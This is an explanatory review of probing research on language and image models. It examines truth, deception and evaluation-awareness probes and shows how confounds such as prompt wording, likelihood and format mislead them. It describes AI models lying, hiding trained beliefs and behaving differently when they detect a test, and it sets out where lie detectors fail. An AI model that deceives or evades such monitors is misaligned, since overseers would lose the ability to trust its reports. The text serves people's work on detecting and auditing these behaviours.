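Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* that this failure depends on the layer. They fitted directions at every layer of four fairly small models. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, directions fitted on affirmative statements separated new true and false affirmative statements almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, their AUROC in layers 4 to 10 was close to 0, so they ranked almost every false statement above almost every true one, as a direction for matching names would. In the middle layers, the directions fitted on affirmative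 statements also worked on negated ones.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, had explained the inversion with two directions instead of one. Let τ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let *p* be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The part of the activation that depends on truth is then

$$\tau\,\mathbf{t}_G + \tau p\,\mathbf{t}_P$$

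The vector **t**_G stands for truth in general, while the contribution of **t**_P reverses when the sentence contains a negation. Fitting on affirmative statements gives the direction **t**_G + **t**_P, but true and false *negated* statements differ along **t**_G − **t**_P. The dot product of the two is

$$(\mathbf{t}_G + \mathbf{t}_P)\cdot(\mathbf{t}_G - \mathbf{t}_P) = \lVert\mathbf{t}_G\rVert^2 - \lVert\mathbf{t}_P\rVert^2$$

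If **t**_P is the longer vector, this is negative and the direction ranks false negated statements above true ones. The measurements by Poulis and colleagues fit the formula well. At layer 7, **t**_P explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and **t**_G about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each explained about 33%, and by the middle layers **t**_G dominated. Using equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels **t**_P from the difference of means at any layer.

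*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) disputes Levinstein and Herrmann's conclusion. Bao, Zhang and colleagues hypothesised that success on negated statements depends more on the language model than on the probe, and tested this on Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which is a lenient threshold. The layer-by-layer results still support part of their argument, because the same method and sentences gave either a good direction or an inverted one depending on the layer.

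### True statements are usually likely ones

A model trained on a lot of factual text also tends to assign higher probability to true statements than to false ones. A "truth" direction may therefore represent how probable a statement is. Marks and Tegmark had already considered this possibility in 2023.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, built a dataset that reverses the association. They showed a model a scoring rule that rewards false answers, followed by example questions with false answers. A false answer to the next question then became more likely than a true one. This was one of three stress tests that they ran on eight linear probes from earlier work on truth, lies and deception. Every probe failed at least one of the three.

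The likelihood test also has a confound. Because the scoring rule rewards false answers, a false answer is also what the context calls for. A probe that responds to whether the model is doing as asked could therefore fail this test without responding to likelihood.

### How far truth directions transfer

In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) fitted a probe on TruthfulQA, a popular dataset for measuring truthfulness, and found that its accuracy was close to guessing on some other datasets. Probes fitted on more than 40 varied datasets generalised better.

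The 2026 results are mixed. Poulis and colleagues fitted a direction on single-step sums like "37 + 15 = 52". It had a mean AUROC of 0.96 on statements about cities, and 1.0 when the model was prompted to judge correctness. Sums and statements about cities share almost no vocabulary, so this is good evidence of something more general than matching names. The direction could still reflect likelihood, since a correct sum is probably also more expected than an incorrect one.

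Directions transferred poorly when judging a statement took several steps. One task was to judge whether exactly two cities in a list were in a given country. A direction fitted on lists of two cities reached an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five, while one fitted on the longer lists reached 0.82. The model therefore represented some usable information about the longer statements, but along a different direction.

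The direction also depended on the prompt. For simple facts, the direction fitted on bare statements was almost perpendicular to the one fitted on statements that followed the question "Is the following correct?" Directions from differently worded questions were similar to one another, so asking for a judgement changed the direction more than rewording the question did.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) propose that a model has some truth directions that work across many domains and others that are specific to one. This would explain how researchers can correctly report both broad transfer and sharp failure in the same model. To predict how well a probe would transfer, they used a cosine that accounts for the covariance of the activations, and it explained at least 95% of the variation in performance. Plain cosines ignore covariance, which is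 one reason a small angle between two directions doesn't guarantee similar scores.

In their steering experiments, the specific directions affected the model's output more than the general ones did, although the general ones were good for detecting truth across domains.

### Deception as an instruction

To collect lies, researchers need a model that lies, and the easiest way to get one is to tell it to. In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built a widely used deception probe from such instructions. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe the recipe:

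1. Take a simple statement, such as one that begins "The blue whale is the".
2. Place it in the model's reply after the instruction "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world".
3. Place the same words after the same instruction with "a deceptive person" in place of "an honest person".
4. Record the activations over the reply, except for its last five tokens.
5. Fit a logistic regression to predict which instruction came first.

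The researchers supply the reply, so it is identical in both versions. Leaving out the last five tokens keeps the probe from learning whether the statement turns out to be true. With such strict matching, the instruction is the only difference in the text, but it is also the only reason to think that the model's intent differs. The probe could represent an intention to deceive, the word "deceptive", or the act of playing an untrustworthy character, and we can't tell which from these pairs.

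The probe reached an AUROC above 0.96 on tests that included concealed insider trading. The original study also reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) found a discrepancy in the released code that sets the threshold. Correcting it lowered the share of deceptive replies caught to 73.2%.

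Natarajan and colleagues then fitted the standard pair on Gemma 2 9B, a smaller model, and tested it on ten datasets. The AUROC averaged 0.689. It was highest, at 0.984, on a game with an explicit instruction to lie in the prompt, and lowest, at 0.374, on part of MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to lie. Probes fitted on each dataset's own examples reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The activations therefore contained enough information to separate the replies, though these probes may also have used features peculiar to each dataset.

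An AUROC of 0.374 is worse than guessing, so on that part of MASK the probe tended to rank honest replies as more deceptive than lies. In one example, the prompt told the model to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation. An airline executive asked whether Boeing had known about software problems before two fatal crashes. The model answered truthfully, but the standard probe flagged the answer as deceptive. The researchers suggest that the probe may respond when a reply departs from what the role calls for. The probe also flagged many harmless pieces of fiction.

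Across 2,000 probes fitted with different prompts, facts, layers and token selections, the choice of prompt pair explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the facts. The prompt pair's share was almost the same, 71.0%, on the much larger Llama 3.3 70B.

They conclude that the pairs capture deceptive *intent*, because changing the intent in the prompt matters much more than changing the subject of the facts. But a probe that responded only to the prompt's wording would also depend heavily on the prompt, so the 70.6% is consistent with either explanation.

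To fix this, they wrote separate pairs for 16 kinds of deception, such as concealment, bluffing and white lies. Choosing the best of the resulting probes for each dataset raised the average AUROC from 0.689 to 0.797. This overstates the gain, because they chose each probe using the same data they scored it on. In a fairer test, they used new synthetic examples of each kind. The probe built from that kind's pairs ranked in the top three in 8 of 16 cases, compared with 3 expected by chance, and beat the standard probe in 12.

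### Doing as told

von Klinski and colleagues tested whether lie detectors respond to obedience. They gave a model a question such as 7 + 6 and told it to put the answer in square brackets. The correct reply, "(13)", uses the wrong brackets, and the incorrect reply, "[11]", uses the right ones. If a probe has learned that dishonesty goes with breaking rules, it will tend to flag the correct reply. Many earlier probes strongly followed instruction compliance, likelihood or another concept that had accompanied truth in their training data.

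Their largest dataset covers role-play. They had models play 15 characters, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and asked each character about facts it would deny. The final dataset has 8,916 responses from three models, half of them false answers in character and half true answers from the ordinary assistant.

At first, the system prompt alone was enough to predict the label, since every false answer followed a character's prompt and every true one followed the assistant's. The researchers therefore added a version with both answers under the character's prompt, and many probes did badly on it. In this version, the false answer was the one that suited the character and followed the instructions, so any probe that relied on those properties would reverse the labels.

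Whether this counts as a failure depends on the intended concept. An actor who plays a flat-earther isn't lying in the ordinary sense. The researchers define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the default assistant consistently says, because a false claim can mislead a user whatever the reason for it. A monitor for false medical advice should pass their test, but a monitor for plots against the user doesn't have to.

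They also fitted a new linear probe on elementary facts, with added examples in which the answer conflicts with an instruction. It passed all three stress tests and performed best overall. They designed its training data with obedience in mind, so its success on the brackets test is less surprising than on the other two. The result still shows that a linear probe can avoid these confounds if its training examples separate them from the concept.

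### When a false answer is a lie

A common definition of a lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false. Anyone can check whether a statement is false, but it is harder to establish what the speaker believes.

Liars' Bench is a large collection of honest and dishonest replies that Kretschmar and colleagues built in 2025. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), it counts a reply as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answers correctly. This rule excludes honest mistakes, but every lie that fits it comes with an instruction to deceive, so the labels reintroduce the confound in the honest–deceptive pairs.

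The benchmark also has other kinds of lies, and Kretschmar and colleagues found that existing detectors performed close to chance on many of them. Testing a probe on kinds of lies it wasn't fitted on is a sensible check, but of the four models in *Audits Need Access*, only Llama had examples of all three held-out kinds. A difference between models could therefore reflect which kinds of lies were available for each.

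Instead of instructing a model to lie, researchers can train it to give false answers. Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute point out that such a model may not be lying either. A model trained to claim that the sky is green may have come to represent the sky as green, or it may only have learned to produce that answer. They examined seven families of such models and found little evidence that the models held the beliefs they supposedly concealed.

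They then trained 13 models that write out the hidden belief in their reasoning and deny it in the final answer. One of these treats every user as female. It uses the feminine form of the verb when asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, but claims not to know the user's gender when asked directly.

On prompted lies, two activation probes and a classifier based on output probabilities had median balanced accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85, where 0.5 is guessing. On the trained models, their medians fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. The best of the three was the researchers' new probe, fitted on conversations in which someone asks the model whether it lied. A language model that read the written reasoning did better, at 0.82, but the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed the lie.

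The drop could mean that the detectors relied on the instruction to lie, or that training changes how a model represents a lie. The experiment can't separate these two explanations. Verifying the lies is also somewhat circular, because proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says already requires a kind of lie detector. The 13 models therefore cover only lies that someone can detect in at least one setting.

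### Tests that look like tests

A model that recognises an evaluation might behave better than usual during it. Researchers look for this recognition by comparing activations on test prompts with activations on everyday requests. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) built probes from the difference between the mean activations on the two sets, and compared them with simple classifiers based on prompt length or special tokens.

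Test prompts differ from everyday requests in more than length. Many are multiple-choice questions in a fixed layout, while users write loosely. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, crossed the two properties, with a language model rewriting ordinary requests as benchmark questions. One probe was fitted only on benchmark questions and ordinary chat messages of similar length, as is standard, and another on all four combinations. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe classified as tests:

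| Prompts | Standard probe | Probe fitted on all four |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational test prompts | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary chat messages | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Chat messages rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe was 99% accurate on the two kinds of prompts it was fitted on, but 51% accurate across all four. It had evidently learned the benchmark layout, because rewriting the chat messages in a formal academic tone without that layout had almost no effect.

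The sources of the prompts may partly explain why the second probe seems to fix the problem completely. The conversational test prompts are opening lines from a dialogue benchmark and contain little sign of a test, so a probe that gets all of them right may have learned to recognise that benchmark. The probe was evaluated on prompts from the same four collections it was trained on, so it could do this without detecting tests in general. The rewritten messages are also ambiguous, because it would be reasonable for a model to represent a question with four lettered options as a test, even if the question came from a real user's request.

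### Thirty-six ways to announce a test

Another approach is to keep the task fixed and change only the words around it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses 16 pairs matched in style, length and topic. In each pair, one version presents a task as a benchmark item and the other presents it as a request for help. The paper concludes that the probe is unlikely to capture unrelated features, but the pairs still differ in the words that identify the task as a test.

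Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, measured how much those words affect the direction. Noël combined six ways of announcing a test with six ways of suggesting ordinary use, which gave 36 pairs of framings around the same tasks. Directions fitted with the same framings on different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, compared with an average of 0.37 for directions fitted with different framings.

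About 27% of the squared length of a typical direction was common to all 36, so its cosine with the common part is roughly 0.52. The average of six directions that share no framing would have a cosine of about 0.83 with the common part, if their other components are unrelated. The common part is a better candidate for "being tested" than any single direction, though it could still include something else that all six announcements share.

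The choice of framing also changed whether test awareness appeared to rise or fall with model size. Two published studies that used these probes found opposite trends. Across four sizes of the same model, Noël's 36 pairs gave correlations with size from −0.99 to +0.94, with 21 positive and 15 negative. Four models are very few for a correlation, but the trend for a given pair was similar on separate halves of the scoring data, so random variation between the scored prompts doesn't explain the spread.

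The data used to score these probes were also confounded. The usual set contains 400 prompts, in which the tests are synthetic multiple-choice questions and the ordinary prompts are real user requests. A classifier that used only how often each word appeared separated the two with an AUROC of 0.993. Words like "choice" indicated a test, and words like "write" indicated a request. Prompt length alone gave 0.595, so a researcher who checked only length would have missed most of the problem.

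When the two groups look so different, even a meaningless direction can separate them if the researcher picks the best layer. Noël randomly swapped the labels within the contrast pairs from one published study. For the largest model, the resulting directions averaged an AUROC of 0.70 or 0.72, depending on the prompt layout, compared with 0.69 for the published direction.

A study of 15 models found a correlation of 0.60 between size and test awareness, which fell only to 0.56 after Noël corrected for choosing the best layer. The data for a stronger check weren't available. Models may still represent being tested, but a score from a single pair of framings is a poor basis for comparing them.

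### Code with one fault

Using programs as examples seems to avoid these problems, because an automatic test suite can label them and a small edit can break them. Ribeiro and colleagues first fitted directions on loosely matched pairs like those described earlier, each made up of a benchmark's own solution and a language model's failed attempt. They then replaced the failed attempts with copies of the correct solution that contained a single fault, such as a minus sign in place of a plus.

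They expected the closer match to give a better direction. To test it, they had the direction choose the correct program from four candidates, where guessing gives 25%:

| Fitted on | Tested on | BigCodeBench | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-fault pairs | New single-fault pairs | 83.3% | 71.6% |
| Single-fault pairs | One correct program in four | 19.6% | 47.6% |
| Loosely matched pairs | One correct program in four | 56.7% | 52.8% |

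The single-fault direction did slightly worse than the original on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. On BigCodeBench, where programs use outside libraries, it did worse than guessing. Part of that loss came from using the single-fault pairs to choose the layer. Using BigCodeBench to choose it instead raised accuracy to 32.9%, still far below 56.7%. Rewriting the faulty programs with other variable names and structures made almost no difference.

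The researchers attribute the gap to the difference between a damaged copy and an independent attempt. A direction that detects damage may not help judge a program that takes a different approach from the start. Likelihood may also contribute, because a randomly inserted fault often makes code look odd, while a model's own failed attempt usually reads naturally. A direction that represents odd-looking code would separate the single-fault pairs well but help little with fluent candidates. An analyst could check this by comparing the direction's scores with the probability that the model assigns to each program.

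The 56.7% may also overstate how well the original direction identifies correct code. Its positive examples were the benchmark's solutions and its negative examples came from language models, so the direction may partly reflect who wrote the code. If the four candidates differ in the same way, that would help the direction pick the correct one. Directions fitted on two other collections reached only 35.2% and 21.5% on BigCodeBench.

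These results are a reason to be careful with minimal edits, but not to give up matching. One could match each correct program with an independent failed attempt by the same model, of similar length and style. Both programs would then read naturally and have the same author.

### Using a partly confounded detector

Cooney and colleagues distinguish a strong and a weak hope for lie detectors. The strong hope is to support claims like "this model does not believe it has goal G" with at least 95% confidence. They consider this well out of reach of current methods. The weak hope is that a detector can be one auditing tool among several, even if it responds to general misbehaviour instead of lying. An auditor who wants to prevent harm may not care whether she has found lying or some other misbehaviour.

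The numbers support the weak hope when lies resemble those used to test the detector. Suppose 100 of 100,000 replies are lies, and a detector catches 73% of lies while flagging 1% of honest replies. It flags 73 lies and 999 honest replies, so about one in 15 flagged replies is a lie. Someone reading replies at random would read about 1,000 on average to find one lie.

A confound can undo much of this benefit. If 5% of the honest replies are fiction and the detector flags all of them, false alarms rise to about 5,900, and only one flagged reply in 82 is a lie. Reading the flagged replies is still better than reading at random, and an auditor who knows about the problem can filter out the fiction first. But filtering can't recover lies that the detector misses. If the detector relies on an instruction to deceive, it may never flag a model that conceals something without being told to, so a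 low score would be no reason to trust that model.

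## Testing whether a direction matches its name, and repairing it

Researchers usually judge a direction by its accuracy on examples held out from fitting. These come from the same folders as the fitting examples, so they have the same confounds. In the two-neuron example with grass in 90% of the striped pictures and 10% of the others, the difference of means, (1, 1.6), was 90% accurate but missed nearly all the striped pictures without grass. Probes fitted on pictures that supposedly lacked the object also kept most of their accuracy.

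A better test has to measure concept alignment, which is how well a direction captures the intended concept rather than its correlates. No single number measures this, but several tests each detect a particular kind of failure.

### Separating the concept from the confound

The most direct test uses examples in which the concept and the suspected confound vary independently. For stripes and grass, the analyst collects equal numbers of pictures with both, with only stripes, with only grass, and with neither. The difference of means is 52% accurate on such a set, because it misclassifies nearly all the pictures that have just one of the two attributes. Devbunova's probe for test prompts, which fell from 99% to 51% accuracy, failed in the same way.

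The analyst should report accuracy separately for each group, since an average can hide a group in which the direction misclassifies almost every picture. She also needs enough pictures in the rare groups, because with 50 pictures, an accuracy near 50% is uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way.

The test covers only the attributes she thought to separate. A direction can pass on grass and still depend on lighting.

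### Swapped backgrounds

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested directions for their 148 kinds of object by replacing the backgrounds of the test pictures with random images that didn't contain the object. They called the resulting score "hard accuracy". Software can, for example, cut a horse out of a field and paste it onto a beach, which helps because real pictures of horses on beaches are hard to find.

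They compared ordinary probes with directions trained on outlines of the objects. They fitted the outline-trained directions' weights so that the weighted activations at each position predicted whether the object was there. They also tried "pooled" versions, which give each channel the same weight at every position. Each set had 50 training pictures, and random guessing scores 0.5 in both accuracy columns.

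| Direction | Accuracy | Accuracy, swapped backgrounds | Share of positive score inside the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 0.829 | 0.551 | 0.161 |
| Difference of means | 0.804 | 0.535 | 0.143 |
| Trained on outlines | 0.633 | 0.590 | 0.231 |
| Average of classifier and outline-trained | 0.831 | 0.571 | 0.193 |
| Ordinary classifier, pooled | 0.848 | 0.571 | 0.186 |
| Trained on outlines, pooled | 0.728 | 0.607 | 0.225 |

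The ordinary classifier lost about 85% of its advantage over guessing when the backgrounds changed. The outline-trained direction lost about a third, but its advantage was much smaller to begin with. Even the best direction in the table got only 61% of the altered pictures right, so none of them reliably detects objects on unfamiliar backgrounds.

The pasted pictures are also unnatural. A cut-out can have a hard edge, the wrong lighting or an impossible size, any of which could change the activations. A control in *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) helps to estimate how much this matters. They sorted ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes, such as dogs and vehicles, and pasted each object onto two kinds of background: one from another picture of the same class, and one from a random class. Both kinds of picture are artificial, but the random background no longer indicates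 the object's class.

A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet was 96.2% accurate on the original pictures, 82.3% on same-class backgrounds and 76.3% on random ones. About 70% of the total drop therefore occurred with backgrounds from the right class. Some of that loss may come from mismatched backgrounds rather than pasting, since a same-class background can still put a water bird in a forest. But unnatural pictures can clearly lower accuracy a lot.

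Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues used the same kind of network and didn't report such a control, so the fall from 0.829 to 0.551 probably overstates how much their probes relied on backgrounds. The threshold could also have caused some of the fall. If pasting lowers every picture's score by the same large amount, the probe labels every picture negative and its accuracy is 50%, even though it still ranks the pictures correctly. Measuring AUROC as well would show whether this happened.

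The comparison between methods is more convincing, because all the directions were tested on the same pasted pictures. The outline-trained direction beat the ordinary classifier by about four points, a modest improvement but well above the standard deviation of less than one point across five runs.

An analyst can run a cleaner test by copying the design in *Inference Dynamics* (2026), which places the same object on a same-class background and a random one, keeping the object's pixels, position and size identical. A difference in score within a pair should mostly come from the background's content. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) adds a control by placing cut-out objects on plain black, plain white or random noise. If a "horse" direction gives a horse on plain white a low score, the direction may depend largely on the background, although the low score could also arise because a plain background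 is unusual.

### Where in the picture the score comes from

A probe's score is a sum, so the analyst can divide it among the positions in the picture. With *P* positions and channels *c*,

$$\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{a}+b=\sum_{p=1}^{P}\left(\frac{b}{P}+\sum_c v_{c,p}\,a_{c,p}\right)$$

Each term in the outer sum is one position's contribution, and she can lay these contributions over the picture as a map. The last column of the table gives the share of the positive contributions that fell inside the object's outline.

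This test found a confound that the other visual checks had missed. Many "building" probes responded to the upper corners of the picture, presumably because sky there indicates an outdoor scene. Pooled probes responded to those corners much less.

The shares are hard to judge without a baseline. A map spread evenly over the picture would score 0.16 for an object that fills 16% of it, so 0.161 might be no better than chance. Checking location also can't reveal a confound that is part of the object, such as wheels for "car". Activations in late layers combine information from a wide area, so a high contribution at the car's position may partly reflect the road around it. Concepts like "greyscale" or "urgent" have no location to check.

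### Changes that shouldn't matter

A horse remains a horse in a mirror image, so mirroring a picture shouldn't change its score much. Let Δ**a** be the change in the activation when someone mirrors the picture, adds noise, removes the colour or replaces the background. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues measured robustness as

$$R = 1 - \text{average of } \frac{|\mathbf{v}\cdot\Delta\mathbf{a}|}{\lVert\Delta\mathbf{a}\rVert}$$

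for a unit vector **v**. The ordinary classifier scored 0.989 for mirroring and 0.938 for new backgrounds, which looks nearly perfect. But in a layer of 100,352 numbers, a random direction would score about 0.997, because it is almost perpendicular to any given change. The classifier's shortfall of 0.062 for backgrounds is about 25 times that of a random direction.

A random direction would pass this test and detect nothing, so robustness is informative only alongside accuracy. Robustness is most useful for comparing two directions that detect the concept about equally well. The analyst also has to choose changes that are irrelevant to the concept. Removing colour is a fair test of "horse" but not of "red". If she trains the probe on mirrored pictures, she needs a different change for the test.

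### Control labels

Some probes succeed because they can memorise almost anything. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this by giving each word in a vocabulary a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising which word has which label.

Hewitt and Liang then compared accuracy on real and random labels, using activations from the language model ELMo. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The network could learn nearly any labelling, so its accuracy on the real labels is much weaker evidence about the activations. They call the gap between the two scores selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the network.

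High selectivity is a sign that the activations contain something related to the labels, but that something may be a confound. Barez and colleagues make a stronger claim, treating high selectivity as a sign that the model encodes the property itself. If the analyst shuffles all the labels in the stripes example, accuracy on new pictures falls from 90% to about 50%. The direction therefore looks highly selective, even though most of its accuracy comes from grass.

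*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) also criticises the use of random labels, because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but gets one fixed label in the control task. This makes the control task unnaturally simple and rewards pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that reached 74.48% on random labels and so looked unselective, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Success on random labels doesn't necessarily come from the probe alone, because the activations may also contain information that helps with the control task.

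A better version shuffles the labels within groups that share the suspected confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will help the model solve a task when inserted elsewhere. Early activations helped more often, so a probe could score well using position alone. The control therefore shuffles labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in the other, so they had learned more than position.

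For stripes, the analyst would shuffle the labels among the grass pictures and, separately, among the others. Ninety per cent of the grass pictures would still be labelled "striped", so a direction for grass alone would score 90% on the shuffled labels. The difference of means also scores 90% on the real labels, so its selectivity is about zero, which correctly shows that stripes add nothing to its accuracy. Like the separated test set, this control only works for confounds she can label.

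### Looking at the inputs that score highest

Sorting inputs by score and looking at the top few can reveal confounds that nobody listed, and it is worth doing because it takes only minutes. But the top inputs may not be typical examples of the concept. In *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) studied a feature for pale staining in tissue samples and suggest that such a feature may respond most strongly to empty slides, which have very little stain but aren't what a pathologist means by a pale sample.

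Meissen and colleagues used a language model that accepts images to describe each feature from example pictures, then tested how well the description predicted the feature on new ones. Descriptions based on the most extreme pictures scored 63.6% for tissue samples and 65.0% for satellite images, compared with 69.9% and 70.8% for descriptions based on pictures sampled from above the 40th percentile. An analyst should therefore look at pictures from several parts of the range, including the middle.

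The same procedure can test a name. She gives the name to a person or model that hasn't seen the scores, asks which new pictures it fits, and compares the answers with the direction's scores. She can also try rival names. If "striped animal" predicts the scores better than "striped", the original name is too broad. The pictures must include some that fit one name but not the other, because both names would predict the scores equally well in a folder of zebras.

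Even a well-chosen gallery shows only which features occur together. In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) move an activation along one direction and use an image generator to draw the result. Comparing the pictures before and after helps show what the direction changes. One direction automatically named "tracks" turned out to represent a central view down a receding railway line, not rails in general. The generator may add unrelated changes, so checking several pictures is worthwhile.

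### Retraining the network

An analyst needs to test more than one network to claim that "networks trained this way use irregular heartbeats to detect disease". In *Can We Trust Concept-Based ECG Explanations?*, Jennah, Indjaren and colleagues (2026) tested such claims with a network that detects atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, in ten-second pieces of electrocardiogram. The pieces came from a database of 84 recordings, each about a day long. The network reached an AUROC of 0.976 on new patients.

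They fitted directions at three depths for each of three concepts: irregular timing, ectopic (abnormal) beats, and distance from a change of rhythm. They then used TCAV to test whether moving along each direction raised or lowered the prediction of fibrillation. These concepts are more common during fibrillation, so a direction might represent the diagnosis instead of the concept. To control for this, they refitted every direction using only ten-second pieces without fibrillation. Six of the nine results stayed the same, one reversed, one lost significance and one gained it.

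They then trained four more copies of the network, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the training data. The table shows how many of the five networks had a significant positive (+) or negative (−) association after the control.

| Concept | Early layer | Middle layer | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular timing | 5 + | 2 +, 2 − | 3 + |
| Ectopic beats | 5 + | 3 +, 2 − | 4 + |
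| Distance from a rhythm change | 2 +, 3 − | 4 − | 2 +, 2 − |

In the final layer of the original network, the association for distance from a rhythm change was strongly negative both before and after the confound control. In two of the four retrained networks, it was significantly positive. The result therefore depended on the random seed, which the confound control alone would not have shown.

Jennah and colleagues count three of the nine combinations as replicating, four as reversing and two as inconclusive. Their rule requires a replicated result to be significant in the original network, but one of the three, distance from a rhythm change in the middle layer, wasn't. That leaves two, both in the early layer. These two are fairly modest evidence, because if every sign were a coin toss, all five networks would agree about once in 16 cases.

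A reversal doesn't prove that the direction has the wrong name, because two networks may both represent irregular timing but use it differently. Some reversals may also involve very small effects, since TCAV counts only the sign of each sensitivity. Conversely, a confound in the data can persist through repeated retraining because every copy learns from the same examples.

Whether to retrain the model depends on the claim being tested. An auditor who wants to know about one deployed language model doesn't need to retrain it, and usually couldn't afford to. She can still refit the direction on different examples to see whether the result is stable.

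### Steering and its side effects

If adding a "formal" vector makes a model write more formally, that doesn't show that the vector represents formality, partly because steering usually changes other things too. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured 67 behaviours in three language models while steering one behaviour at a time with a difference of means. Another model graded the answers from 1 to 4.

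Between 33% and 50% of the pairs tested had a significant side effect, or roughly 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, while random directions changed scores by about 0.007. Much of this followed one pattern, in which answers became more elaborate or more terse.

Comparing vectors isn't enough to predict these effects. Cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variation, and some pairs of concepts affected each other in opposite ways. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Steering along a direction with a low cosine similarity to the refusal direction could still change refusal.

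Measuring side effects is necessary, but it doesn't reveal their cause. A "concise" vector might reduce explanation because the concise examples also covered simpler topics, because the model represents conciseness and reduced explanation along overlapping directions, or because short answers have less room for explanation. To test the first possibility, the analyst can refit the vector on examples matched for topic. If the side effect shrinks, topic was probably a confound.

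### Why successful steering doesn't identify the direction

Even a vector with the intended effect and no visible side effects may not match its name. Venkatesh and Kurapath give a simple argument for this. Let *J* be the matrix that describes how the model's output scores respond to small changes in each neuron. For small changes, steering with **v** shifts the scores by α*J***v**. Now add a vector **n** that the later layers ignore, so that *J***n** = **0**:

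$$\alpha J(\mathbf{v}+\mathbf{n}) = \alpha J\mathbf{v} + \alpha J\mathbf{n} = \alpha J\mathbf{v}$$

Both vectors have the same effect, so we can't tell from the output which one represents the concept. If there is one such vector, there are infinitely many, because any multiple of **n** works too.

In the stripes example, suppose the later layers ignore the second neuron, which responds to grass. Steering with the clean direction (1, 0) then gives the same outputs as steering with the confounded direction (1, 1.6), so a successful steering test would not reveal the confound. The two directions are still very different as detectors, since the confounded one ranks an empty lawn above a striped shirt indoors.

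The proof holds only where the linear approximation does, and only if **n** has no effect on any prompt. A vector that the model ignores on one prompt may matter on another. Language models also have more output scores than neurons in a layer, so a vector with exactly zero effect may not exist. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the size of the ignored space from how activations varied over 200 prompts. But activations from 200 prompts can vary in at most 199 independent directions, even if the model uses more, and they can be nearly constant along a direction that still affects the output.

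Their experiments support a weaker conclusion. When they added random perpendicular vectors to steering vectors for five traits, the measured traits changed by an average of 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations. Differences below 0.2 are usually considered negligible. But in a separate test on familiar prompts, the average difference reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. They attribute this to noisy classifiers.

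In the smaller model, adding a perpendicular vector of the same length as the steering vector moved the next-token scores by 85–105% as much as steering itself had, but the trait score didn't reflect the difference. This undermines the usual test, because the steering vector and its sum with the perpendicular vector have a cosine of only 0.71.

A similar problem occurs in image networks. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that moving along a "dog" direction raised the scores of dog breeds in about 70% of cases, compared with about 50% for most unrelated classes. Every method of fitting the direction passed this test, including those that averaged barely above chance on images with swapped backgrounds.

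### Four repairs

When a test exposes a confound, the analyst can change the examples, the fitting method or the finished direction. Each repair requires some prior knowledge and can remove part of the concept.

| Repair | What she needs to know first | What it can remove by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Add hard negatives | Which inputs have the confound but lack the concept | Features the concept shares with those inputs |
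| Rebalance the sets | Whether each example has the confound | Part of the concept that she labelled as a confound |
| Subtract a confound direction | An accurate direction for the confound | Everything the two directions have in common |
| Use masks | Where the concept is in each picture | Surroundings or overall shape that help define the concept |

Adding hard negatives is often the easiest repair, but it can take a surprising number of them. If 90 of 100 striped pictures contain grass and only 10 of 100 negatives do, adding 80 empty lawns to the negatives raises their share of grass only to 50%. Matching the 90% in the positives would take 800 lawns. Adding 80 lawns to the negatives and 80 striped pictures *without* grass to the positives takes far fewer pictures and brings both shares to 50%.

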